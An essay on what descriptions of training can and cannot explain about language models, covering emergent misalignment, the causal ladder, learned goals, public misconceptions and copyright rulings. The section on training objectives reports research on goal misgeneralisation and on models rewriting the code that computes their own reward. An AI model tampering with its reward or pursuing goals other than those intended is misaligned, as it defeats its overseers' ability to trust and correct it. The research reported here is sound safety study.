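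Several groups have since tried to explain the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of OpenAI's models before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active corresponded to morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behavior. On this account, the model had already learned to write as an unpleasant character during pretraining, and fine-tuning on insecure code made it more likely to do so.

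This explains how the effect spreads, but not why training produces it instead of a model that writes bad code and is otherwise unchanged. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models with as few as half a billion weights on bad medical advice. In follow-up work, Soligo and colleagues had to add a penalty to the loss to train models that gave bad medical advice without changing their other answers. For a given change in the weights, the general solution fitted the examples better than the narrow one. Emergent misalignment is therefore a case of implicit bias, here towards the solution that needs the smallest change in the weights.

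Someone who described the fine-tuning only as fitting the model to 6,000 examples would have correctly predicted more insecure code. They would naturally have guessed that answers about dinner guests would stay the same, because the examples don't constrain those answers. A more precise description in terms of regression avoids this mistake. Fine-tuning is often close to linear, and when it is, the change in any answer depends on the tangent kernel between that question and the training examples. If the same weights matter for deceiving a programmer and for praising a dictator, training on the first will affect the second. But the kernel depends on what the model learned in pretraining, so nobody can work it out from the 6,000 examples alone.

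## Arguments about what a description of training can explain

Some people conclude from the way language models learn that the models can't reason, plan or understand at all. Their argument usually goes like this:

1. Training procedure X produced the system.
2. X is only regression, or only next-token prediction.
3. Therefore the system lacks capacity Z.

The first two statements don't mention Z, so the third can't follow from them. The missing premise is that no product of regression or prediction can have Z. Adding it makes the argument valid, but that premise needs evidence, and the word "only" doesn't provide any.

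The premise that training on prediction can't produce a given capacity is false for some capacities. Training on a prediction loss produced the small network that adds numbers by rotating angles, and Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line. Before anyone looked inside these models, "it only predicts the next token, so it can't choose a rhyme in advance" would have sounded as convincing as the same argument about reasoning.

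### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I*, call this pattern the redescription fallacy. Someone commits it by denying that a system has a capacity simply because the system can be described in less abstract terms. They compare it to arguing that a piano can't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

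The fallacy covers descriptions of a model's operations and descriptions of its training target. "Matrix multiplication" describes what a running language model does, just as "hammers striking strings" describes what a piano does while someone plays it. Such a description can be complete and still explain very little. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, point out that one could write a whole model as a single enormous formula and still not know why it gave a particular answer. "Next-token prediction" describes the target that developers set during training, but leaves open what the model does internally to meet it.

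Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, identify two mistakes about the training target. One is to forget that developers train models further after pretraining, for other purposes. The other is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The second mistake matters more, because a critic can easily avoid the first by saying "only prediction and rewards" or by discussing only models without post-training.

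Defeating the argument doesn't show that the capacity is present. A piano with randomly tuned strings is also a collection of hammers and strings, but it won't produce much harmony. Millière and Buckner accept this, and suggest that researchers start by assuming a language model is a "Blockhead" and then look for evidence against that assumption. A Blockhead is an imaginary machine, described by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table. Millière and Buckner also accept that facts about an untrained model can set limits. For example, complexity theorists have proved that a transformer can't solve some problems with many sequential steps unless it writes out intermediate results.

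Their account of representation suggests what positive evidence would look like. Suppose a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". If it represents the subject as plural, a probe should find that information in its activity, and erasing the information should spoil the choice of verb. They also propose a test for errors. If the model wrongly chooses "is", researchers can check whether the probe reads "singular" and whether changing the activity to "plural" corrects the verb. If both happen, the model made its mistake because it represented the subject wrongly.

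Part of the disagreement about whether these systems can reason is over what "reasoning" means. Some philosophers say that a reasoner must take its premises to support its conclusion, which a system without beliefs can't do. Others require only that a system apply the same procedure whatever the subject matter. The evidence that Millière and Buckner review is mixed on whether language models meet this looser definition. Language models can form a general circuit for syllogisms, but other parts of the model can override it when the conclusion conflicts with what the model has learned about the world. Models trained to write out their reasoning have sometimes done better after training on nonsensical steps. A more careful description of the training couldn't settle which definition is right.

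### Pearl's ladder of causation

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped to develop the mathematics of cause and effect, has the best case that the missing premise is true for some capacities. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels, often called the ladder of causation:

- Association, P(y | x): how likely is a customer who buys toothpaste to buy floss as well?
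- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): what will happen to sales if we double the price?
- Counterfactuals, P(yₓ | x′, y′): this person took an aspirin and the headache stopped, but would it have stopped anyway?

The "do" distinguishes setting x to a value from seeing that x has that value. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl puts deep learning on the lowest level, "side by side with textbook curve-fitting exercises". He argues that a system belongs there, whatever its objective, as long as it optimises some property of the observed data and refers to nothing outside them. This is his answer to researchers who sometimes object that deep learning is designed to avoid overfitting, whereas curve fitting is designed to maximise fit.

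Here is an example with invented records of 1,000 people.

| | Takes vitamins | Doesn't take vitamins |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 400 people, 360 healthy | 100 people, 90 healthy |
| Doesn't exercise | 100 people, 10 healthy | 400 people, 40 healthy |

Of the 500 people who take vitamins, 370 are healthy (74%), compared with 130 of the other 500 (26%). In one causal model that produces these numbers, exercise makes people healthy, and people who exercise also tend to buy vitamins, which do nothing. In another, vitamins give people energy, so more of them exercise, and the exercise makes them healthy.

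Now suppose everyone takes vitamins. If the first model is right, half the population still exercises, and the share of healthy people is ½ × 90% + ½ × 10% = 50%, the same as before. If the second is right, 80% of people exercise, the same rate as vitamin-takers now, and the share is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

Both models fit the table perfectly, and would fit a million more records from the same population equally well. A network trained on such records could learn every percentage in the table, but no loss function would favor the right causal model. If the network answered the question about intervention, its choice between 50% and 74% would have to come from an implicit bias or some other source of information. It would help to know whether people started taking the vitamins before they started exercising, but the table doesn't record that.

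Experiments don't settle every question on the top level either. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. A patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case but not in the second.

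### Text that describes experiments

The vitamin example illustrates a limit on what anyone can infer from one kind of data, whatever method they use. If a coin flip had determined who took vitamins, the same regression with the same loss would have estimated the effect of the intervention correctly. The problem is the source of the data, so "curve fitting" is a misleading name for it. A table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) accordingly puts supervised learning on the first level and multi-armed bandits, which learn by trying actions and observing the results, on the second. By the same reasoning, a language model that learns from rewards for its own actions also gets information from the second level.

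*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the strongest recent version of Pearl's claim, arguing that virtually all current language models learn exclusively from observational data and are therefore "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". But the proof applies only if the data contain no information about interventions, and ordinary text contains a lot of it. For example, a medical article about a randomised trial gives the result of an intervention, even though a language model receives it as just another string of tokens. The paper acknowledges that supplementary causal knowledge removes the impossibility. It also claims that any apparent causal reasoning must come from regularities in the training data instead of genuine understanding, which could be true but doesn't follow from the proof.

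A more modest objection is that models can recite causal facts they have read but can't work out new ones. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network can learn how to experiment purely by imitation.

In the main experiment, five variables, A to E, affected one another in ways that changed with every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then chose the best intervention for raising a target variable. A transformer-based agent learned to predict the expert's recorded actions, much as a language model learns to predict text. In all the training episodes, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, E depended mainly on D, and the agent had to discover this through its own experiments.

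The agent's rewards were close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's method better than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

This result refutes the argument that a system trained only to predict can't find out about causes. Passive training gave the agent a method for getting the causal information it lacked, and the agent then used it. The result doesn't contradict Pearl's theorem, because the recordings showed interventions and their results, and the agent still had to intervene during the test when observing wasn't enough.

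Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model with 70 billion weights and no fine-tuning could apply such strategies to new cases when its prompt contained examples of experiments with explanations. In other tests, explanations in the training data let agents generalise correctly even though the rest of the data completely confounded the possible causes. Pearl's theory would predict this, because an explanation can supply causal information that correlations lack.

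Assumptions can supply it too. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) studies models trained to answer questions on the top level, in a setting where y = βx + u, with u standing for everything else that affects y. If β is 3 and someone has x = 2 and y = 7, then u must be 1, so x = 5 would have given y = 16. This answer follows from the assumed form of the equation, and the models were trained on the true counterfactual answers.

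Training can limit causal reasoning in other ways. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes poor answers to counterfactual questions to the training data, which mostly cover what actually happened. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, argues that transformers trained on next-token prediction don't learn to rely only on the causally relevant earlier tokens, and that more data or larger models don't fix this. If that holds outside his artificial setting, a real limit follows from a description of training. However, his remedy is a different training algorithm for the same kind of network, so the limit comes from a particular objective and not from curve fitting in general.

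### Fitting a model or teaching a student

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that training large networks often resembles teaching mathematics to a student. He grants that the mathematics and code of deep learning look almost exactly like those used to fit a statistical model.

| | Fitting a statistical model | Teaching a student |
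|---|---|---|
| Result | An approximation to one function | A skill that helps with other tasks |
| More data, of mixed kinds | Can make learning harder | Helps |
| Progress | Diminishing returns | New abilities can appear suddenly |
| Choice of loss and data | Matters a great deal | Different courses teach the same skill |
| Difficulty | Most examples are about equally hard | Some problems are harder for everyone |

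The contrast in results is the strongest argument. A network can learn a representation from unlabeled images, for example by filling in missing parts, and a simple linear classifier can then use it to sort the images into classes. Barak also describes an experiment that joined the early layers of a network trained without labels to the later layers of one trained with them, with little loss of accuracy. A regression for a single target wouldn't normally produce anything so reusable. But the Recursive Feature Machine learned useful features by repeating kernel regression, which shows that the important distinction is between fixed and learned features, and regression can use either.

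The evidence on mixed data is less clear. In Barak's statistical example, some points in a dataset follow one function and some follow another, and learning is hard because the learner can't tell which function applies. In text, the context usually makes this obvious, and a statistician would also have much less trouble if a column identified the source of each point. More data can also do harm, as when fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made its answers to unrelated questions worse.

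Sudden progress doesn't distinguish the two columns either. Researchers have observed delayed generalisation in linear regression and kernel methods, and two-layer linear networks learn in abrupt steps. Diminishing returns are common in deep learning as well. In Barak's statistical example, halving the error takes four times as much data, but the convolutional network that learned to tell dogs from horses needed 9.6 times as much. Barak's evidence for sudden abilities in language models comes from comparing only three model sizes, as he points out.

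The claim that the loss and data don't matter much is partly right. Simon and colleagues report that convolutional networks and transformers do about equally well on images when they get the same data and computation. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But similar results can come from different internal methods, as the Clock and Pizza networks show. GPT-4's accuracy also depended heavily on how often a task appeared in the training data, so the choice of data matters more than the comparison with a student suggests.

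Barak acknowledges that differences in difficulty appear in many kinds of learning, so they don't favor either picture. He also cites the training log of a large model at Meta, in which engineers switched optimisers partway through and considered replacing the activation function. The log shows engineers acting like a teacher who tries another approach, but it gives little information about what the network learned.

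Barak doesn't claim that the student comparison is complete. Using it to argue that a network understands mathematics would be the redescription fallacy in reverse, because calling training "teaching" doesn't show that the network has a capacity, just as calling it "regression" doesn't rule one out.

### Short code and long descriptions

A simple and perfect account of the training code may not lead to an equally simple account of the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in a few pages how it distinguishes a cat from a dog.

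They explain the difference with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. For Go, nobody knows a short set of rules that gives perfect play or even assesses positions well, and each rule that people add still leaves a lot to learn. Recognising objects is more like Go. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and nobody could derive such facts from a general principle. At the time, researchers couldn't readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 weights, and even the compressed versions weren't readable.

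The training code is short because the data supply almost all of the information. The code, the data and the random choices made during training together determine the network completely, but a language model's data contain trillions of tokens. The modular addition network has a short description, which is consistent with this argument because one line of arithmetic generates all of its possible examples.

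Lillicrap and Kording conclude that we understand networks best through their architecture, loss and learning rule, and that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains learn and develop. Their argument is strong against the hope for a short description of everything a network does, but weaker against partial descriptions. Researchers can predict that suppressing a model's "rabbit" feature will change the rhyme without knowing what the model has learned about unrelated subjects such as balloons. Lillicrap and Kording said in 2019 that no one familiar with the available methods would claim to understand models such as GPT-2 well. Interpretability has improved since then, but mostly by explaining particular behaviors.

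They also doubt that physics offers a way around the problem. A few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, describe a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past. But each brain cell may be different, and its connections can reflect experiences from many years ago.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues are trying to build something like a physics of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. They want it to start from the training procedure and make quantitative predictions about the training process, final weights, hidden representations and performance. They accept that it must leave out detail to be useful. They aim to predict averages and other coarse measurements, which they hope follow similar laws in very different networks.

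This largely avoids the objection from Lillicrap and Kording, because a theory can predict how fast the loss falls without listing what the network has learned about balloons. One success is a way to choose the learning rate for large models. With the usual scaling of weights, the best learning rate falls as a transformer gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. It stays nearly constant under the rich scaling, in which features keep changing at any width, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

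Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. They add a third level, psychology, which covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect all three to be necessary, with interpretability connecting the other two.

Emergent misalignment shows how the levels can fit together. The praise for dictators is a psychological finding, the feature for morally questionable characters is a biological one, and the bias towards the smallest change in the weights is a physical explanation. Each explains something the others don't, and nobody has yet derived the feature from the physical explanation.

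Simon and colleagues invite readers to write down a formula that distinguishes cats from dogs by their pixels, to illustrate why learning mechanics can't settle questions of meaning on its own. They also list basic problems the theory hasn't solved. It can't yet predict from first principles how fast a large model's loss will fall as the model or its data grow. It has no accepted definition of a feature and no good mathematical description of natural data. The last gap may be the most serious because, according to Lillicrap and Kording, most of a network's complexity comes from the data.

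### Training objectives and learned goals

People also make the opposite mistake and assume that a system must want whatever its training rewarded. They conclude that a model trained to predict text wants to predict text, and that one trained on rewards wants rewards. This argument is missing a premise too, which is that training always makes the training objective the system's goal.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues (2019) explain why knowing the training objective may not be enough to identify what objective, if any, a trained network pursues. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally among possibilities and scores them by an objective that it represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because people designed it to, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A trained network could likewise do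 what it was trained to do without searching. It could also search for ways to meet an objective that matched the training objective on the training examples but differed elsewhere. The paper compares this second possibility to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success without making it their only aim.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe a simple case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Going right had brought the agent just as much reward during training as going for the coin. The agent still avoided obstacles on the way, so it hadn't lost its skill at the game.

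Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a related point about how rewards enter the calculation. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the update after an action is

change in weights = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of that action

The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces the action. The network needn't receive the reward as an input or represent it. Suppose button A gives a reward of 1 and button B gives 10, but the untrained network presses B only once in a million tries. There is about a 99% chance that it never presses B in 10,000 tries. In that case, every update makes A more likely and the network learns to press A, even though a system that wanted reward and knew about both buttons would press B.

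One reply is that this describes what usually happens under certain training methods, and that some systems do pursue reward. A program that predicts the reward of each possible action and picks the highest pursues reward because someone programmed it to. A network might also learn to seek reward if doing so worked across many training tasks. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks with flaws that the models could exploit for higher scores. In a small share of later trials, the models rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which they hadn't been trained to do.

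Another reply is that training objectives are still good evidence about goals, especially when the training is varied. If the coin in the video game had appeared in many different places, running to the right would have earned less reward than going to the coin, and training would have corrected the habit. This seems right, but it means that predicting a system's goals depends on the training data as well as the objective. Varied training also can't rule out every goal that differs from the objective only in situations that never came up in training.

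The definition that Hubinger and colleagues use is also hard to apply, because it requires evidence of an internal search. The addition network represents angles, but nobody has found an objective in it. Choosing a rhyme in advance doesn't by itself show that Claude compares many possible endings. The agent in the video game may have learned only a tendency to move right. The experiment shows that its behavior generalized differently from the reward, but it can't show whether the agent had a goal.

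A description of training can still rule out some pressures towards a goal. A system with the goal of predicting accurately might try to make the text more predictable, for example by steering every conversation towards repetition. In ordinary pretraining, the text is fixed in advance, so a prediction can't affect the token that follows it, and the loss never rewards such steering. When a model learns from rewards for text it writes, its earlier tokens affect what comes later, so this reason for ruling out steering doesn't apply.

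## What the public, the press and the courts take training to be

People who argue about whether curve fitting can produce reasoning agree that a language model computes its answers using weights set during training. Many chatbot users believe something else, most often that the chatbot looks up stored answers.

### What surveys find

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and weighted the results to represent the country. One question was about what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the published data, gives these shares:

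| What the system is doing | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on answers that a human writes in the background | 6% |

Regular users did no better. Only 27% of them chose word prediction, and 44% chose the database.

On another question, about how AI learns to write, 39% chose the correct answer, that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written down rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. So at least 11% of respondents knew that the system learns from text but didn't choose word prediction. They may have imagined training as filling a database, which would make the two answers consistent.

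The Pew Research Center got quite different results in May 2023, when it surveyed 5,101 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. *What Americans Know About AI, Cybersecurity and Big Tech* (Sidoti and Vogels, 2023) reports that 32% correctly said that models like ChatGPT create responses from word patterns learned from Internet text. Another 9% said that the models search the Internet and summarise the top results, 4% that they give a prewritten response, and 3% that they randomly rearrange the user's keywords. 53% said they weren't sure, as the instructions had told them to do if they didn't know.

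Two-thirds of the people who chose an explanation in the Pew survey were therefore right, compared with 28% in the Searchlight survey. The Searchlight shares add up to 100%, so hardly anyone can have answered "don't know". Some of the 45% who chose the database probably had no opinion and picked the most familiar option. The wording differed too. Searchlight's correct option described the system as "guessing", which would put off anyone who thinks chatbots are usually right, and Pew didn't include a database as an option. The surveys were two years apart, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the wording.

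The database answer is also ambiguous, because many chatbots can now search the web. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, avoids this ambiguity by specifying in its test questions that the chatbot can't search the web or use other lookup tools. In one question, the chatbot cites a court case that doesn't exist. The correct explanation is that it predicted likely text, as it does when its statements are true. One of the wrong explanations is that it retrieved the wrong entry from a database. Another question asks about a correct answer. Together, the two questions could identify people who think a chatbot looks up its true answers and makes up its false ones.

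Interviews can show what people believe when they aren't choosing from a list of answers. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), eight participants described ChatGPT as something like a very powerful search engine, six described it as a system that produces text from patterns, and four had hardly any idea how it works. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the lookup explanation isn't popular only because multiple-choice questions offer it.

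More recent surveys mostly test vocabulary or associations, which don't show whether people think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. YouGov (2026) found that 34% of 1,000 Americans, and 41% of those who use AI daily, knew what "LLM" stands for. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), 29% named chatbots as the first kind of AI that came to mind, and 3% named search engines.

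A multiple-choice question shows which of the offered descriptions people find most plausible, but not whether they would have thought of it themselves or whether it affects what they do. Mishra suggests that believing that chatbots use a database leads people to trust them too much. That seems likely, but testing it would require comparing how much people with different beliefs trust the same answers.

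### Autocomplete

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) collects the slogans that journalists, critics and researchers use to describe language models. Many began as limited analogies, and Lin complains that people reuse them as complete explanations.

The phrase "glorified autocomplete" has no single author. People who use it usually mean that a chatbot does what a phone keyboard does on a larger scale, and therefore can't be doing anything more interesting. The comparison is based on two facts about language models, that pretraining rewards next-token prediction and that a model in use still produces text one token at a time.

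Describing a language model as a predictor of text leaves out the training that follows pretraining. A pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with more quiz questions, because questions often come in lists. After training on demonstrations and preferences, it answers "Paris". Rewards can take a model even further from its original predictions. Suppose people on the Internet usually get a certain problem wrong, so the pretrained model gives the right answer a probability of 1%. If developers reward right answers, that probability can rise close to 100%, and it is then no longer an estimate of what people would write.

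Some people who know about this later training mistakenly picture it as a removable filter on a neutral model. Lin uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a counterexample. Some of its political censorship came from filters in the official app, which interrupted or overwrote answers, but some was learned in training and stored in the weights. Other groups reduced this learned censorship by training the model further or editing its weights.

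The autocomplete account also leads people to expect, wrongly, that a model can only produce typical text, or an "average of the internet". A model learns a set of probabilities, and the text it produces also depends on how the software picks from them. Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Ordinary sampling picks the least likely word one time in five. Lowering a common setting called temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, giving 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. This makes the text more predictable without changing the model's weights.

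Lin attributes most bland output to such settings and to later training that favors generic phrasing. The blandness is still real, and Lin cites a study in which stories written with a model's help were each more creative but more similar to one another.

### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Shmitchell introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that the race to build larger language models was expensive and harmed the environment, that the training data were too large to document and overrepresented dominant views, and that readers mistake fluent text for the work of someone who means something by it. In their account, a language model joins sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning.

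The claim about meaning is based on the fact that pretraining on text compares tokens only with other tokens, so nothing in the loss connects the word "rabbit" to a rabbit. Lin points out that this claim was only one part of a broader argument, and that the parts about data and costs don't depend on it.

The phrase leaves out what a network may build to predict the tokens. The Othello network, for example, tracked a board it was never shown. A defender of the phrase can reply that this board, made of activity in the network, isn't connected to any real board, so meaning is still missing. That may be right, but it is an argument about what counts as meaning, and "parrot" is still a poor description of the computation.

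A network trained on modular addition correctly answered nearly all of the sums missing from its training data, so it is wrong to expect that a model can only rearrange sequences it has seen.

Similar ideas appear in official rules. Lin quotes the editorial policy of the Association for Psychological Science, which warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this sets language against science and ignores systems that check their output against sources. The objection seems a little harsh, since fluent text can be false and authors should take the warning seriously. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from the warning that a language model can't produce sound scientific text.

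### The blurry JPEG

In February 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published the essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* in *The New Yorker*. A JPEG is a compressed image file that saves space by discarding detail. Chiang began with a photocopier that saved memory by storing similar-looking parts of a page only once. When workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan, the copy gave the same area for three rooms of different sizes. The labels were sharp, so readers could not tell from the copy that they were wrong. Chiang argued that a chatbot's made-up facts are errors of the same kind.

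The compression analogy has a sound mathematical basis. An ideal compression program that uses a model's predictions needs log₂(1/p) bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p. The pretraining loss is the same quantity in different units, so training a model to predict text better also makes it better at compressing that text. Lin, too, describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training data.

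The best way to compress data may be to find the rule that produced them, which the comparison to a JPEG leaves out. Chiang made this point himself, noting that the smallest file from which one could recover a million worked sums would contain a calculator program. He took GPT-3's frequent failures at sums with large numbers as evidence that it had not learned the principles of arithmetic. Later research supports him on some networks and not others. The Llama model that Nikankin and colleagues examined relied on many overlapping rules of thumb, but the modular addition network learned a general method.

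The JPEG comparison also suggests that a model keeps everything it was trained on, equally blurred, but memorisation is far less even, as the comparison between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim* showed. Teachers sometimes overcorrect. In *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching people about AI, a card headed "ChatGPT is not a database" says that the model doesn't store all the texts seen in training. That is true, but a reader could easily conclude that it stores none of them.

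### Learning like a brain

The comparison with brains is older than all of these. In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an early trainable network, as a model of how the brain stores information. The similarity is real, since both brains and neural networks learn partly by changing the strength of connections between many simple units.

Comparing training to human learning leaves out large differences in how the two work. Backpropagation sends error signals backward using the same weights that carried activity forward, and neuroscientists have not agreed on an equivalent in the brain. Training also uses far more data. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day would need several hundred thousand years to hear as much text as Olmo 3's pretraining used.

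According to Lin, computer science papers increasingly describe their systems in human terms, and news coverage amplifies this language. It can lead people to expect, wrongly, that a chatbot keeps learning from its conversations as a person would. In ordinary use, the chatbot's weights don't change. It can use what a user said earlier because the software includes the conversation in its input. If it seems to remember something from an earlier conversation, the software has probably saved a note outside the model and added it to the input. The company may use the conversation to train a later model, but that is a separate decision.

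The comparison has also influenced judges. In June 2025, US federal judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use. He compared the authors' worry about competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, because one person can use a model to produce countless competing works in very little time. His objection was about what people can do with the model, so it would apply even if the model had learned exactly as a child does.

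### Grown, not built

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of advanced AI, titled a chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "Grown, Not Crafted." They argue that engineers understand the process that produces an AI system but not the system itself, and so can't choose what it will want. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attributes a milder version to his colleague Chris Olah, that these systems are grown more than they are built.

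This account is the most accurate of the five about where the weights come from. It contradicts the belief, held by a third of Searchlight's respondents, that programmers wrote the rules. It is also compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's point that short training code can produce a network with no short explanation.

Comparing training to gardening understates how much developers choose. They select the data, write the loss and decide which answers to reward. The comparison also wrongly suggests that nobody can predict the result. McCoy and colleagues predicted from the training objective which ciphers would be hard for GPT-4, and Cohen and colleagues could predict the sharpness of a small network from its learning rate.

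The conclusion about what AI systems will want doesn't follow solely from the fact that nobody designed the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares offer further arguments, including the comparison with evolution that Hubinger and colleagues also used. The agent that ran past the coin shows that training can produce behavior its designers didn't intend, but not how often this will happen or how serious it will be.

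### Do the weights contain copies?

Judges sometimes have to choose among these descriptions, although writers can use several at once. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contains copies of its training data, and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

The London case was about Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images claimed that Stability had infringed its copyright by training the model on Getty's pictures. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty dropped this claim at the end of the trial because it couldn't show that any of the training happened in the UK. It also dropped a claim about the pictures the model produced, after Stability agreed to block the relevant prompts.

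That left the narrower claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the UK. Adde explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026) that Getty argued making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith dismissed the claim on 4 November. She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an infringing copy, but held that a model that has never stored or reproduced any of the works is not one. She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Sookman, 2025). Chambers notes that Getty had acknowledged that the weights don't store the images.

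Getty won on some points. Paul, Weiss report that the judge found evidence that Getty's pictures were used in training, and held that offering the weights for download in the UK amounted to importing them. She also found a small number of trade mark infringements, because early versions of the model had produced pictures with Getty's watermarks.

The German music rights society GEMA sued two companies in the OpenAI group over song lyrics by nine German authors. Klos (2025) reports that both sides agreed OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the main question was whether the models had memorised them. GEMA showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorising the lyrics and outputting them were both unlawful reproduction.

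According to CMS's summary of the reasoning, it was enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics. The court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed in the model only as probability values spread over many parameters. OpenAI relied on a German exception for text and data mining. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court accepted that this exception covers copying to create a training dataset, but not training the model itself. The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) adds that the court rejected a claim that OpenAI had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

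Neither case is necessarily over. The Munich ruling came from a court of first instance. In London, the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the "infringing copy" question on 16 December 2025 but refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI: Focus On Trade Mark Infringement*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* puts the appeal hearing in November 2026. Because Getty dropped its claim about training, the appeal can't settle whether training a model in the UK would infringe copyright.

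The two rulings contradict each other less than they seem to. They concern different models and different works, and the Munich court had evidence that the model had output lyrics, while in London Getty accepted that the model didn't store its pictures. Popular lyrics appear on many websites in nearly identical form, so a language model would probably memorise them more readily than an image model would memorise an ordinary stock photograph.

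The Munich court was right that text stored as probabilities is still stored. Suppose a song has 100 words and the model gives each correct next word a probability of 0.99. Ordinary sampling then reproduces the whole song about 37% of the time. If each probability is 0.9, that happens about once in 38,000 attempts. But if the software always picks the most probable word, both models reproduce the song every time. Whether the system reproduces the song therefore depends on the software's settings as well as the weights, and there is no obvious point at which a pattern becomes a copy.

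If a user pastes in a song and asks the model to repeat it, the output isn't evidence that the weights contain the song. The simplicity of GEMA's prompts is therefore an important part of its evidence.

The London judgment is technically weaker where it describes Stable Diffusion as a model that has never stored any of the works. That may be true of Getty's pictures, but not of all training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tried prompts for the 350,000 most duplicated images in an early version's training data and recovered about 100 near-exact copies. This is a very small fraction, even though these were the images most likely to be memorised. Still, because a pattern specific enough to one image is a copy of it, the same model can both learn patterns and store copies.

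Getty's watermark is an example from the same case. Stable Diffusion could reproduce it because it appears on so many different photographs, even if the model had memorised none of them.
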